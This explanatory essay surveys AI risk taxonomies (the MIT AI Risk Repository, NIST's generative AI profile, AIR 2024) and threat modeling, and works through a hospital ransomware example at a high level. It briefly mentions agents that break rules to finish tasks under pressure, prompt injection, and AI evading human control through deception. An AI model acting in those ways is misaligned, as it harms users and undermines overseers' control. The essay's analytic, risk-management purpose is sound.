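# Shared AI risk taxonomies and repositories as a common vocabulary for threat modeling

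## Threat models, and why developers want shared names for risks

An AI risk taxonomy is a set of defined categories, often nested, for sorting the ways that artificial intelligence could cause harm. Universities, governments, standards bodies and companies have published many of them in a short time. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project based at MIT, drew on 74 documents that classify AI risks, all but five of which appeared after 2020. It is a repository, a database that gathers risks from many sources. Other groups build an ontology, a machine-readable model of concepts and the typed relations between them, such as "control mitigates risk". All these groups intend their catalogs for use outside their own organizations, and hope that companies, auditors and regulators will come to use the same terms.

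The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a particular use for shared risk terms. Each publishes a frontier safety framework, a policy on which severe risks it assesses in its models and what it does when a model becomes too dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organization METR, counts twelve such policies. They name risks in a word or two, such as "cyber" or "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), so a reader has to consult the threat model to learn what a developer fears.

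### What a threat model contains

A threat model states who or what could cause a harm, the steps involved, the AI capability used, the target and the resulting damage. Developers adapted the practice from cybersecurity and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It wants each scenario to include the threat actor, the vulnerabilities they exploit, the attack techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. Analysts should also record their assumptions about tools, skills and resources, because an attack that requires years of training poses a different risk from one that a beginner could carry out.

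Capability, hazard, harm and risk have distinct meanings. A capability is something an AI model can do, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a piece of software. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and that capability becomes one once someone could use it against a working system. Harm is actual damage to people, property, rights, institutions or the environment. Risk is the possibility of harm, usually expressed by its likelihood and severity, though standards differ on the exact definition. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) stresses that capabilities are "risk sources, not risks in themselves". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticizes most published risk estimates for measuring only what a model can do. It argues that a capability score is an input to a risk model, whose output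 should be in units of likelihood and harm.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a threat actor by six attributes: technical skill, existing knowledge of the field, level of organization, available equipment and infrastructure, money, and the length of time over which it can plan and work. These matter because an AI model can fill some gaps better than others. It may provide missing knowledge to a group that already has money and servers, but it cannot provide a laboratory to an amateur working alone.

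Whether the actor has to be a person is less settled. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modeling as the branch of risk modeling that usually involves an adversary who intends harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids the term because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. Yet *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models use dangerous tools under pressure, sets out a conventional-looking threat model in which the actor is the AI agent itself. The agent has no malicious aim but breaks a rule to finish its task when it runs short of time or resources. Developers also use the term loosely. The company Magic, in a policy that METR quotes, lists autonomous replication and adaptation among its "threat models", next to cyberoffense. The words "who or what" in the definition above allow for both human and non-human threats.

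In principle, an assessment follows from the threat model step by step. Analysts may start from a harm, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and trace the steps that lead to it. Or they may start from something models can already do and ask what harm it might lead to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) finds that good threat modeling typically does both. Analysts then look for bottlenecks, the steps that give attackers the most trouble, and ask whether a model could get an attacker past one. They test the capability that matters at that step. The developer also sets a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which it must act.

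OpenAI's policy is to keep a threat model for each risk area it commits to assess, which it calls a Tracked Category, and to set capability thresholds to match that model. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks the company down because it makes no explicit commitment to have outsiders validate them. In its guidance for the whole industry, the Frontier Model Forum asks companies only to "consider" mapping their threat models explicitly to evaluations.

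### A hospital held to ransom

A criminal group might use an AI model to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom. Ransomware, a malicious program that locks a network's data until the victim pays, is older than capable AI, so there is a record of what it does without AI. Criminals now use AI in these attacks too. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covers a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security firm Semperis, in which 84% of surveyed victims reported attacks where criminals exploited AI. Victims cannot always see what tools their attackers used, so the figure is uncertain. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026) describes a September 2026 case in which attackers combined human and AI work and took financial data.

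*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) offers a template for describing such an attack. It describes nine attacks by actor, target and vector, where the vector is the sequence of events that turns a threat into a harm. Two of the nine are ransomware attacks on organizations with money and sensitive data, a group in which the paper includes health care.

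In that template, the actor is a criminal gang that wants money. Murray and colleagues put the attackers in their ransomware scenarios at level three of a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. The target is a hospital that can tolerate little downtime and has an outdated patient portal open to the internet. The table lists each step, the capability the gang uses, and a matching test that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

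| Step | What the AI model does for the gang | A test of that capability |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a way in | Gathers public information about the hospital's staff and systems | Tasks in collecting open-source information |
| Get in | Exploits a flaw in the patient portal, or writes a convincing phishing email | Capture-the-flag challenges; phishing simulations |
| Spread | Moves from machine to machine and gains administrator rights | Cyber range exercises |
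| Steal and lock | Writes code that copies out patient records and encrypts the originals | Tasks in writing malicious code |
| Demand payment | Drafts the threat and handles the negotiation | No matching test in the Forum's list |

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model works in a sealed environment on a task with a definite answer, such as breaking into a virtual machine. A cyber range is a larger simulated network, which the Forum notes may have no defenders. Both measure what an AI agent can do by itself. A controlled trial is better suited to the case of a gang that uses the model as an assistant. Some people attempt the task with the model and others with existing tools, such as a search engine. The difference in their performance is the uplift, or the extra ability the AI system gives.

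Uplift is measured against a baseline, which here is the same attack without AI. Murray and colleagues estimate their baseline largely from past incidents. They break the risk into four quantities: how many groups attempt such an attack, how often each tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Multiplying the four gives roughly the expected damage per year. In their model an attempt succeeds only if every step does, which explains the attention to bottlenecks. If four independent steps each succeed half the time, the whole attack works about 6% of the time. Raising one of those steps to 90% nearly doubles that, to 11%. Help with a step that already succeeded 95% of the time could raise the overall chance by only about a twentieth of its previous value.

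Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems of 2025 added risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and none of the four quantities was the main factor in every scenario. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also acknowledge that neither of the two benchmarks they relied on measures social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, so they had to extrapolate from scores on hacking tasks.

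Ransomware was already harming hospitals before attackers made much use of AI. The yearly number of ransomware attacks on US health care organizations more than doubled from 2016 to 2021, and nearly 75% of those on hospitals affected patient care, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. The 2017 WannaCry outbreak infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. Infected hospitals in England cancelled 13,500 outpatient appointments in the week of the attack, and *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* values their lost activity at £5.9 million. A developer would therefore overstate its model's contribution if it counted every ransomware attack on a hospital rather than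 only the difference from this baseline. Jackson and colleagues expect that difference to become harder to measure, because attackers are adopting AI in ways that are not obvious from outside.

The harm includes the ransom, the stolen records and the delayed care, and it spreads beyond the hospital under attack. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* summarizes a study by Pham and colleagues of people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and went to facilities near a hospital under attack. The share who survived with good neurological outcomes fell from 40% to 4.5%. Murray and colleagues, for simplicity, count harm in US dollars, which leaves out such deaths unless somebody assigns them a dollar value. Two analysts who agree on every step of the hospital attack could still disagree widely about how bad it is.

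### One name for different risks, different names for one risk

Psychologists speak of a jingle fallacy when people use one name for different things, and a jangle fallacy when they use different names for the same thing. Slattery and colleagues find the same confusion in writing about AI risk. They give the example of "privacy", which may refer to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

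These threat models have very little in common. A leak can happen without an attacker, and a tester can look for it by prompting the model and checking whether real personal data comes back. Surveillance requires an agency with a supply of recordings or messages and a model that can sift them, which the model could do even if it never repeated a line of its training data. The hospital attack involves another meaning, since the gang steals patient records without the AI model leaking anything.

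Developers' policies show jangle, the use of different names for what looks like the same risk. In METR's list of the threat models each policy covers, Anthropic has "Cyber Operations", OpenAI "Cybersecurity", Magic "Cyberoffense" and Microsoft "Offensive Cyberoperations". Readers can't tell from these labels whether the companies are worried about the same attack.

This is why a common vocabulary is appealing. The US-EU Trade and Technology Council, in a passage that Slattery and colleagues quote, called shared terminologies and taxonomies "essential" to managing AI risk in an interoperable way. Developers have a narrower concern, because many of their cyber thresholds depend on whether a model gives attackers "significant" or "meaningful" help. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such subjective terms may make it harder to compare safety benchmarks across companies, and suggests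 that the field agree on what "significant" uplift is.

### Two claims for shared categories, and the rival view

The case for catalogs rests on two claims. The comparability claim is that shared categories let readers compare threat models. A modest version is clearly true, since METR's list shows that Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation and Meta's does not. The full claim is that a reader can compare two developers' entries under the same heading and see where they differ on actor, target, steps, baseline and harm.

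One claim is that shared categories determine what safety assessments test. Slattery and colleagues recommend that developers use their 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and that auditors build their protocols around the seven broader domains. If the claim is right, adding a category to a widely used catalog would tend to lead to new tests, and developers would rarely test for a risk that no catalog mentions.

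The opposing view is that the categories are too broad for either purpose. In the MIT taxonomy, the hospital attack falls under the subdomain "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", which also covers new biological weapons. Two developers could both report covering this subdomain even if their work had no actor, step or test in common.

Even within a narrower heading such as "cyber", developers set different thresholds. In the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum compiled in January 2026, Microsoft's "high" level describes a model that gives a low-to-medium-skilled actor meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. Meta's first cyber threshold describes the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection. A model that coaches the hospital gang through an old flaw in a patient portal might reach Microsoft's level but fall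 far short of Meta's.

Some taxonomy builders partly concede the objection. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalog for auditors, divides the risk of leaking sensitive information into four mechanisms. The category can be tested only through these mechanisms, and auditing tests exist for two of them, disclosure and memorization, with different probes and severity scales for each. Experts at the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues also wanted benchmarks for specific risk scenarios instead of generic benchmarks. Touzet and colleagues say that existing estimates depend more on which measurements are available than on any scenario of how harm comes about. If that is right, neither the category nor the threat model fully determines what gets tested.

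Comparability also depends on different people classifying the same risk in the same way, which Slattery and colleagues acknowledge they have not yet tested with users outside their team. One company might file the hospital attack under cyberattacks, another under fraud and scams, where the taxonomy puts blackmail, and a third under the compromise of privacy. The taxonomy allows a risk to sit in several domains, but if each company picked only one, they would seem to be describing different threats.

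## The MIT AI Risk Repository

One hospital attack can fit several headings in the MIT taxonomy because Slattery and colleagues built it from published classifications of AI risk, rather than from attacks or an account of how harm comes about. They copied out every risk they found in those classifications, then worked out categories that could hold them all. The version they published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026 has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Other pages still show older totals. Slattery and colleagues had 777 risks from 43 taxonomies in August 2024, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives "over 1,600" from 65.

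The team adapted the Society for Risk Analysis's definition of risk, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", to cover occurrences linked to developing or deploying AI. This definition is loose, so the repository includes many risks.

### Finding the documents

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. They looked for English-language texts that combined a term for AI with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk", "harm" or "hazard". They also checked the works that their accepted documents cited and the works that cited them, and asked experts what they had missed. This gave them 17,288 unique records.

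Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions which records are likely to be relevant and shows those first. They trained it on a random sample of 264 records. They planned to stop once they had screened more than a tenth of the records and at least twice as many as they estimated were relevant, had found nothing relevant in the last 50, and had found four papers they already knew to be essential. A bug left one of the four several thousand places down the queue, so the reviewers switched to a different model and found it within two records. In all, they screened 7,945 records and left 9,343 unread. Stopping rules of this kind aim to catch about 95% of relevant records, so the reviewers probably missed a few.

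The reviewers read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Between May 2024 and December 2025, experts recommended another 122, of which the team accepted 31. Of the resulting 74 documents, 21 came from the keyword search, 13 from following citations and 40 from experts' suggestions. More than half of the collection therefore depends on who was in touch with the team, which is easy to overlook given the size of the original search.

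The team left out documents about a single sector, place or AI tool. After registering their plan, they also decided to leave out documents about a single category of risk. This makes sense for a general vocabulary, but it makes the repository less useful for threat modeling, since a document entirely about biological weapons or network intrusion would probably describe the actors and steps in detail.

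The team copied the name, description and page number of every risk in each document, keeping the original wording. An entry can be a broad heading such as "Privacy risks" or a narrower item beneath one. The team could not extract any risks from two of the 74 documents.

### Two older taxonomies, adapted

The team sorted the entries using "best fit" framework synthesis. In this method, researchers choose an existing framework, sort their material into it, and then revise the framework until it covers the relevant material that did not fit. This is faster than creating categories from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting framework shapes how researchers interpret everything else.

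The repository's team needed two frameworks because the documents classified risks in two incompatible ways, by cause and by type of harm. For causes, they chose Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous artificial intelligence* (2016), which sorts the ways an AI system could become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, through the system's own development). Coders found "cause" too broad to apply, so the team split it into who acts and with what intent. They first used the word "actor", but changed it to "entity" after a reviewer pointed out that nobody calls a gun an actor when a person uses it to kill someone. The resulting Causal Taxonomy assigns each risk one value for entity, one for intent and one for timing.

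| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Entity | Human; AI; Other (the two interact, or the text is unclear) |
| Intent | Intentional (an expected outcome of pursuing a goal); Unintentional (an unexpected one); Other |
| Timing | Pre-deployment; Post-deployment; Other (both, or the text is unclear) |

In the repository, "intentional" has a broader meaning than in everyday speech, because the goal may belong to the AI system. Of the entries about AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals, 51% list AI as the entity and are classed as intentional. Filtering the database for intentional risks therefore returns entries about misaligned models as well as entries about criminals.

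To classify types of harm, the team started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which has six areas, including misinformation and malicious use. One coder applied it to 100 entries and found no category for failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems, races between developers or weak regulation. The team added a seventh area and several subcategories. After another 100 entries, they reworded the labels to cover more than language models and added AI welfare. Coding the remaining 577 entries of the first release led them to separate misaligned goals from dangerous capabilities.

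One early change is directly relevant to the hospital attack. Weidinger and colleagues had a category only for help with writing code for cyberattacks. The MIT team widened it to include weapon development and mass harm. Lethal autonomous weapons had their own category in one draft, but the published taxonomy also puts them under this wider heading. The team chose the broad label, which now covers both ransomware and engineered pathogens, to make room for entries that didn't fit elsewhere.

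The repository's Domain Taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The subdomain added last covers multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another. The AI Incident Database, which labels its incidents with the MIT categories, still lists 23 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains, in short | Share of documents | Share of coded entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 70% | 14% |
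| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems | 67% | 13% |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality | 47% | 5% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and scams | 73% | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency | 52% | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 77% | 19% |
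| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misaligned goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks | 78% | 26% |

### Coding three risks

Here are the published definitions applied to three invented cases. Subdomains overlap, so the team's rule is to choose the single most relevant one.

| Case | Entity | Intent | Timing | Subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
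| A gang uses a model to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm |
| A chatbot repeats a patient's record from its training data | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment | Compromise of privacy |
| Developers choose incomplete training data, and their hiring tool comes to favor some groups | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |

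A terrorist's use of a model to design a pathogen would get the same four values as the hospital attack. Together, the two taxonomies show that a person meant to do harm with a deployed system, but they leave out most of what a threat model contains.

The hiring case has a different problem, which is that its coding depends on how the source describes it. If the source had said only that AI hiring tools reject qualified applicants from some groups, the entity would be coded as AI and the timing as post-deployment, although the events are the same. Slattery and colleagues coded what each author wrote to avoid reading their own views into the texts. As a result, 71% of the entries on unfair discrimination are coded as caused by AI and 13% as caused by humans. Yet the team's own description of this subdomain begins with people's stereotyped beliefs and with the people who write the programs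 and supply the data.

### What the counts measure

The team could code 1,480 entries by cause and 1,506 by domain. The rest were too vague or did not describe a risk. Of the entries coded by cause, 42% attribute the risk to AI and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each account for 35%. Authors place 62% of risks after deployment and 13% before it, and the remaining quarter span both or have no stated timing. The most common combination, at 18%, is a human intentionally causing harm with a deployed system.

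The median document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Multi-agent risks appear in five documents (7%), and AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can feel, appears in two (3%). A document can cover few subdomains by design. For example, one covers only multi-agent risks because that is its subject.

These figures show how often the literature lists a risk, not how likely or serious it is. The number of entries also depends on how finely authors divide a risk. Toxic content accounts for 8% of entries and unfair discrimination for 6%, although nearly twice as many documents mention discrimination (63% against 33%). Authors who write about toxic content seem to split it into many types, such as hate speech, violence and pornography, and each type adds to the number of entries.

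Slattery and colleagues mostly respect this limit. They say that the small share of pre-deployment risks may deserve attention, but that the right share depends on evidence about frequency and severity that their review does not contain. They are less careful when they suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards, because whether a risk is classed as human-caused or AI-caused depends partly on how someone worded it.

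The total of 1,725 needs similar caution. The MIT team calls these "distinct risks" at one point, but it counts equivalent entries from different documents separately. For example, the collection includes three papers by Weidinger and colleagues, whose taxonomy was the starting point for the domains. The team describes risks in these papers as "near-identical" but still counts each paper's list. The number of different risks must therefore be a good deal lower than 1,725, though the team gives no estimate.

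Keeping the duplicates is defensible, because merging two entries requires someone to decide that two authors mean the same thing, and hasty decisions of that kind cause the jingle and jangle confusions. Separate entries let a reader compare the original wordings and return to the source page. The database therefore works well as an index to what people have written but badly as a count of dangers.

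### The case for breadth

Slattery and colleagues concede that they gave up some precision for coverage. They argue that a company working from a short list cannot see what is missing from it, and that an evaluator with the same list will miss the same things. The median framework covers 8 subdomains, which supports their argument, because anyone who used a typical framework as a checklist would skip two thirds of the subdomains. They recommend narrower taxonomies to readers with a narrow concern, such as medical diagnosis.

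That is a good reason to use a broad list when a developer decides which threat models to write. The list helps less with writing them, because the repository contains no estimates of likelihood or severity and nothing on how risks interact, though attacks like the one on the hospital combine several.

Reliability is the other weak point. One person extracted each document's risks and one person coded each entry, with discussion where it seemed necessary. The team reports that reviewers agreed closely on which documents to include (21 out of 23 in one trial and all of them in another), but these figures do not measure whether two people would put the same risk under the same heading. Use by others has not yet shown such agreement either, because the AI Incident Database generated its MIT labels automatically.

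The authors also admit that their causal categories are simplified. Many harms come from people and AI systems acting together, and developers now retrain and update models after release, which blurs the line between pre-deployment and post-deployment. The team reviews new documents twice a year and has promised to announce on the website if it stops updating the database. The site now also has collections of AI incidents and laws sorted by the same risk domains.

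### Asking experts which risks matter most

Several members of the team ran a survey to fill the gap on likelihood and severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own ratings. It had three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

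Experts rated severity only for subdomains in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or similarly large damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts rated each risk under two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and organizations add no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

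These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean probability of catastrophic harm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Concentrated power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

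The ranking means little because only 0.05 points separate the top and bottom of the table. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. They expected pragmatic mitigations to make every risk less severe and to cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics to 7%. Even with mitigations, no risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentrated power. The survey defined pragmatic mitigations in a single sentence, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

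A separate question let everyone choose their top three concerns from the whole list. Cyberattacks and weapons came first with 26.8%, followed by concentrated power with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may notice different risks outside their own field, or care about things the severity scale does not measure.

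The survey also covered who is exposed to AI risks and who should act on them. Slattery told MIT Sloan that a main purpose was to find out "who needs to do what differently". Experts judged users and affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. Experts agreed most at the extremes of the scale. They reached consensus on 81% of the actor-risk pairs they rated extremely vulnerable, but on only 14% of those they rated moderately vulnerable.

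Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as averages of belief and give several reasons they might be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each respondent rated the risks they specialize in. Earlier research has found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for catastrophe by 2030, but one of them defined catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, so part of the gap between these figures and the survey's comes from different definitions. The survey's experts also disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, for which there is often no past record to go by.

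The survey also used the repository's categories. AI welfare received low ratings, and the team left it out of the main charts because the scale could not measure harm to an AI system. The category for cyberattacks and weapons ranges from states' autonomous weapons programs to lone actors with off-the-shelf tools. Readers can't tell from the 21% figure how much of the danger experts saw in attacks on hospitals, or whether any two experts had the same attack in mind.

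One expert participant, commenting on AI that performs worse for some groups, asked whether to rate all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. The same question affects any estimate of uplift. The expert's example was a statistical formula that overestimates kidney function in certain patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover, they might have missed out anyway. The instructions for business as usual describe what governments and organizations do about AI, but don't define a baseline without AI.

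## Risk lists drawn from government guidance, law and company policies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, chose a baseline for at least one kind of harm. A footnote in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) covers AI that performs worse for some groups than others. People can disagree about what to compare such a system with, so the agency used only examples in which someone is worse off than they would be without AI. By that standard, the kidney formula clearly harms a patient only if they could otherwise have had the blood test.

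NIST AI 600-1 is a profile, a document that applies NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, to a particular setting or technology. This profile covers generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required NIST to write it, and the agency published it in July 2024 after consulting a public working group and inviting comments. Companies can choose whether to use it.

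### Twelve risks

The profile lists risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The right-hand column below uses an optional grouping that NIST adapted from a British-led scientific report on AI safety.

| Risk | Meaning | Group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or design help for such weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False content, stated with confidence, that may mislead users | Malfunction |
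| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Easier production of threats, incitement and advice on self-harm or crime | Malfunction |
| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorized use or de-anonymization of personal data | All three |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing needed to train and run models | Systemic |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance across groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike | Malfunction |
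| Human-AI configuration | Relying on AI too much, avoiding it without reason, treating it as human, or becoming emotionally entangled with it | Misuse |
| Information integrity | Easier production of misinformation and disinformation | Misuse |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorized copying of protected work, and exposure of trade secrets | Systemic |
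| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or poorly vetted data, models and software from third parties | Malfunction |

The labels mix outcomes, objects and sources of risk, and some are grouped oddly. For example, human-AI configuration counts as misuse, even though it includes users becoming attached to a chatbot, which is hardly misuse.

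The NIST list puts the hospital attack under information security, and the theft of patient records also falls under data privacy. But information security also includes attacks on AI models, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. The MIT taxonomy puts these two kinds of attack in separate domains. A company that reports having assessed "information security" under the NIST list could have assessed either kind.

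Wording also affects what a tester would look for under the first heading. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) urged the agency to rename its draft category "CBRN Information" as "CBRN Capabilities", to separate the four kinds of weapon, or to do both. The final label includes both words and keeps the weapons together. A chatbot can provide information, but design capability may come from a specialized system trained on biological data. Such a system could help someone create a new biological agent without answering a question in English, so a test that only puts questions to a chatbot would miss that capability.

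### The suggested actions

Most of the profile consists of suggested actions. NIST groups them under the four functions of its general framework (govern, map, measure and manage) and tags each with the risks it addresses, so a reader can look up a risk and find actions to take. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 203 mitigations from these actions.

Action GV-1.3-003 is close to what frontier developers do. It calls for a test plan and a response policy before anyone develops a highly capable model, so that the developer can check periodically whether the model "may misuse CBRN information or capabilities" or offensive cyber capabilities. This wording treats the model as the misuser, whereas the agency's own description of the CBRN risk is about misuse by malicious people. The discrepancy is probably loose drafting, but the two readings need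 different tests: an uplift trial for misuse by people, and a trial of an agent with tools and some reason to misbehave for misuse by the model.

Another action, GV-3.2-005, calls for organizations to engage in threat modeling but does not mention actors, steps or baselines. It is tagged with CBRN and information security but not information integrity, although disinformation campaigns also have adversaries.

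Small faults in the tags affect anyone who filters by them. "Civil Rights violations" is a tag but not one of the twelve risks, and the CBRN tag is worded in two ways.

The working group also shaped the actions by concentrating on four topics: governance, content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from), testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. NIST acknowledges that the actions mostly address these topics. The governance actions mention provenance repeatedly, but none of those on risk tolerance, oversight and third-party suppliers has the environmental tag. So even within one document, the list of risks did not by itself determine what organizations should do.

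### What the profile left out, and what has changed since

In 2024 NIST cited research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did. But in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. In July OpenAI began to treat its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Both companies described these steps as precautions, and neither said it had proof that a novice could make such a weapon with its model's help.

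The agency cited reports that models could already find some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Murray and colleagues estimated that by 2025 AI was adding risk in most of the attacks they modeled.

NIST limited the profile to risks for which evidence existed at the time of writing and explicitly left out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. This rule is sensible for a list that banks and hospitals might use when they buy a chatbot, but NIST applied it unevenly. CBRN risk comes first on the list, even though its section opens with what generative AI may do "in the future" and then cites studies that found little effect.

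Biden's order, in its definition of a powerful "dual-use" model, gives three examples of serious danger, which NIST quotes in a separate draft on misuse: help with CBRN weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control through deception or obfuscation. The profile has entries for the first two but none for evading human control. Its entry on human-AI configuration concerns people trusting a system too much, which can happen even when the system doesn't resist control.

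Another gap is in the coverage of agents. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* compares its categories with those of 18 other frameworks, including the NIST profile, and finds that only frameworks written for agents have strong coverage of agent-specific technical risks.

NIST said future updates might add risks, but it appears not to have revised or replaced the profile. The Eticas taxonomy, from July 2026, still uses NIST AI 600-1 as a completeness check. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (preliminary draft, December 2025) covers the security of AI systems and the use of AI in cyber defense. It follows the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, so it supplements the twelve risks rather than updating them.

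The politics around the profile have changed more than its text. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July his administration's *AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the general framework. If NIST also removed them from the profile, it would probably have to rewrite the entries on information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias.

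### How AIR 2024 turns rules into categories

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* draws its categories from eight government policies and 16 company policies. The government policies are the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and AI Act, Biden's executive order, and five Chinese regulations and standards. The company policies come from nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Cohere, Mistral, Stability AI, DeepSeek and Baidu. For comparison, the paper groups the company policies into 13 sets; OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 rules, for example, are in separate sets.

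The researchers parsed every line by hand because they worried that a language model might hallucinate. They grouped related passages, identified the risk in each, and reworded it so that one risk had one name. OpenAI, for instance, forbade tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified person reviewed it, and Google's rules for its Gemma models forbade the unlicensed practice of professions. The researchers treated legal, medical and financial advice as risks that both policies share, and gave accounting and government services their own categories because only Google mentioned them. The MIT team declined to merge risks in this way. Merging makes policies easier to compare, but the reader has to trust the researchers' judgment that two passages mean the same thing.

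The result is a hierarchy of 314 detailed risks, which roll up into 45 categories, then 16, then 4.

| Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | Security risks; operational misuse | 6 | 38 |
| Content safety risks | Violence and extremism; hate and toxicity; sexual content; child harm; self-harm | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | Political usage; economic harm; deception; manipulation; defamation | 14 | 52 |
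| Legal and rights-related risks | Fundamental rights; discrimination and bias; privacy; criminal activities | 8 | 145 |

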